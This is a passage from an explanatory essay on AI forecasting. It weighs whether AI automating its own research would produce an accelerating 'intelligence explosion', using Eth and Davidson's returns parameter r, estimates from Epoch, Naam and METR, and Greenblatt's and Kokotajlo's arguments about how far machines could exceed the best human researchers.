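Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by only 74 per cent. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once the technology is four times as good.

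The equation includes diminishing returns but no ceiling, unlike Chollet's model, which has a fixed pool of discoveries. The growth rate falls as *A* rises but never reaches zero.

With human researchers, *L* grows slowly. If AI does the research, better software lets the same computers do more research, so *L* rises along with *A*. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on whether the added research outweighs the growing difficulty of the problems.

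Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give an example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of computers runs one AI researcher at first, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the computers to run two. Each later doubling needs more papers than the one before. The table covers two cases, one where the number needed triples each time and one where it rises by half.

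| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, rising by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Returns to effort diminish in both cases. But when the number of papers needed rises by half with each doubling, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. When the number triples, the work grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows.

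Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, *r*, which is how many times the software's capacity doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. In the research equation, *r* is 1/β if researchers never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling then takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The next table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings in the first year |
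|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 5 |
| 1 | The same | 12 |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | No limit after 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | No limit after 2.7 months |

When *r* is below 1, self-improvement slows down but doesn't stop. At 0.7, software capacity would be a thousand times higher after about four and a half years and a million times higher after about 91 years. The second thousandfold gain is possible in this model, but it takes so long that the practical limit is far lower than what the model allows.

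When *r* is above 1, the model predicts infinite progress in a finite time, which can't happen. Ord stresses that a real loop takes time to complete. In the accelerating example with the papers, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours, whereas companies have typically needed months to train their most powerful systems. Growth must also end if software approaches the best that a given set of computers can run, and *r* would then fall to zero. The current value of *r* affects how fast AI approaches that limit, but we can't tell from it where the limit is.

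### Is the loop strong enough?

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put *r* at 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT.

Chess has the lowest *r* of these, and the only one below 1, yet chess engines are far stronger than any human player. They didn't need a self-sustaining loop, because human programmers and cheaper chips kept improving them. Falling research productivity didn't stop chips from improving quickly either. Davidson estimated in earlier work that each doubling of total research spending has halved the cost of computation about seven times, though that estimate may be too high.

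For AI software, Eth and Davidson's best guess is an *r* between about 1 and 4, because figures like Epoch's leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lower it to between about 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computers for their experiments, and some of the software progress may have depended on that. With the number of computers fixed, AI researchers would have to get more out of each experiment. Forethought's later model, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, therefore treats thinking and computation for experiments as separate inputs.

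Eth and Davidson conclude that software progress probably outpaces the growth in effort it requires, and that an accelerating loop is reasonably likely but far from certain. Their final range includes values above and below 1, so a modest error in the data could reverse the answer. They also measure effort by the number of researchers, which misses changes in how good they are.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. That puts its strength, *r*, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for sustaining itself. Even at 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the one before. If the first took one month, the third would take more than 21 years.

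Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. In a second essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026), he reports that the company's use of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) rose 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. That is a steep fall in returns, but the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, and a better-chosen experiment counts the same as a bad one.

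In the same essay, Naam finds that running many AI agents in parallel increases speed, because they can solve many problems at once. It does much less to help AI solve harder problems, and those gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, likewise predicts that repetition and waste will increase as companies add agents and computation, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

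Parallel agents have had some success on hard problems. The 60 copies of Claude improved the result on the zeros of the zeta function, a question specialists had studied for decades. But nobody reported how a single copy would have done with the same total computation, so we can't tell from this case what the other 59 added.

Newer evidence from Anthropic favours a stronger loop. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside the company. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. But *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic withheld the most useful evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check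 how METR reached that figure.

Faster progress doesn't establish that *r* is above 1 either, because a company can also speed up by spending more. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has accelerated while each further gain has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Patel nonetheless expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics in which AI has advanced fastest, because a system can check whether an idea works and try thousands more.

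This disagreement is mostly about pace. Naam expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology, and one section of the September essay is headed "Narrow Superintelligence Is Here Today". Noah Smith, who published the essay and is undecided about an intelligence explosion, wrote in its introduction that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" either way. So someone can doubt that AI will improve itself explosively and still believe the ceiling is far above us.

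### How far beyond the best researchers?

In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tries to estimate how far ahead of people a given amount of software progress would put machines. He measures that progress in *effective compute*, which rises tenfold when new software performs as well as the old software would with ten times the computation.

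Greenblatt guesses that each tenfold increase could give three times as many copies of an AI, each running 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. About two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median.

His central guess is six tenfold increases in the first year after AI takes over AI research, which would add 7.2 standard deviations. The AI systems start slightly below the best humans, so they would end up about 6 standard deviations above them, a larger gap than the one between an ordinary member of the profession and its best. If he is right, AI could gain a large lead even if every step takes ten times as much as the last.

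The data behind the 1.2 are very thin:

- GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. It scored about one standard deviation higher on exams such as the LSAT, which American law schools use for admissions, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 1.4.
- Three successive OpenAI models each gained about one standard deviation in programming contests, but OpenAI gave a figure for the extra computation only for the last step.
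- The weak link between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, and a chart of AlphaGo Zero's training, read by eye, suggests 2 to 4.

The exam and programming results mostly come from within the human range, so applying them to an AI far beyond that range requires an assumption about how the trend continues. Greenblatt tries a more cautious rule based on people's rank in a profession, under which six tenfold increases produce an AI about as good as the best researcher from a million Earths. Under the standard-deviation rule, taken literally, the same increases would produce an AI so good that it would take about 10<sup>21</sup> Earths to find a researcher who matched it.

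Greenblatt prefers the standard-deviation rule but calls the post speculative and the error bars huge. He also says diminishing returns might become severe just beyond the level of the best humans, even if nobody can see them within the human range.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches the future of AI, gives a reason to doubt that diminishing returns to human effort cap how far machines can exceed us. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* discusses *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments to learn the most from each. He estimates that the best researchers learn perhaps ten times as much per experiment as a researcher who is better than 90 per cent of the profession, even though their brains are almost the same size and their genes and experience differ little. The best researchers also differ widely from one another in this skill, whereas they might be about equally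 good if they were all close to a limit.

Kokotajlo reasons that if such small differences between brains produce such large differences in taste, minds with a thousand times the size or experience should be able to do much better. They would need fewer experiments to make the same progress, which would ease the shortage of computation that led Eth and Davidson to lower their estimate of *r*.

The lack of bunching is some evidence against a nearby limit. In noughts and crosses, where adults have reached the limit, the best players are all equally good. But Kokotajlo's factor of ten is an impression, because nobody has measured research taste directly. Some of the apparent gap may come from luck, better colleagues or access to more computers. Greenblatt replied that the argument makes larger returns more plausible, and suggested training AI to predict the results of thousands of experiments,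 a kind of training that is hard to give people. He had no firm view on how much the effect would add.

### When costs would keep machines near us

Costs would keep machines near human level if matching the best people already took almost all the computation anyone could afford, and the next noticeable gain cost many times more. This would also have to stay true, so neither chips nor software could get much cheaper.

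Chess doesn't come close to meeting this condition. The Stockfish developers estimate that an engine on an ordinary processor could match the human champion in a thousandth of the champion's time. Each tenfold increase in time adds 242 points, so giving the engine the full time would put it more than 700 points ahead. An internal Claude model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis using only 14 million tokens, and AI companies run far larger jobs every day.

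A discovery can still take too much computation to be practical. The new algorithms for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication, for example, save no work on problems of ordinary size.

AI research could meet the condition for a while. Eth and Davidson allow that the first AI to match human experts might need thousands of seconds of thinking for each second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But they estimate that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. If that pace held, the computing power needed for the same work would fall a thousandfold in five years.

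Machines are most likely to stay near human ability in work that depends on slow or expensive physical experiments, because cheaper computation doesn't shorten a five-year medical trial. A machine could still do better than us there by choosing better trials. Its lead would depend on how much more it could learn from each trial than the best human researchers do, which no one has measured well yet.
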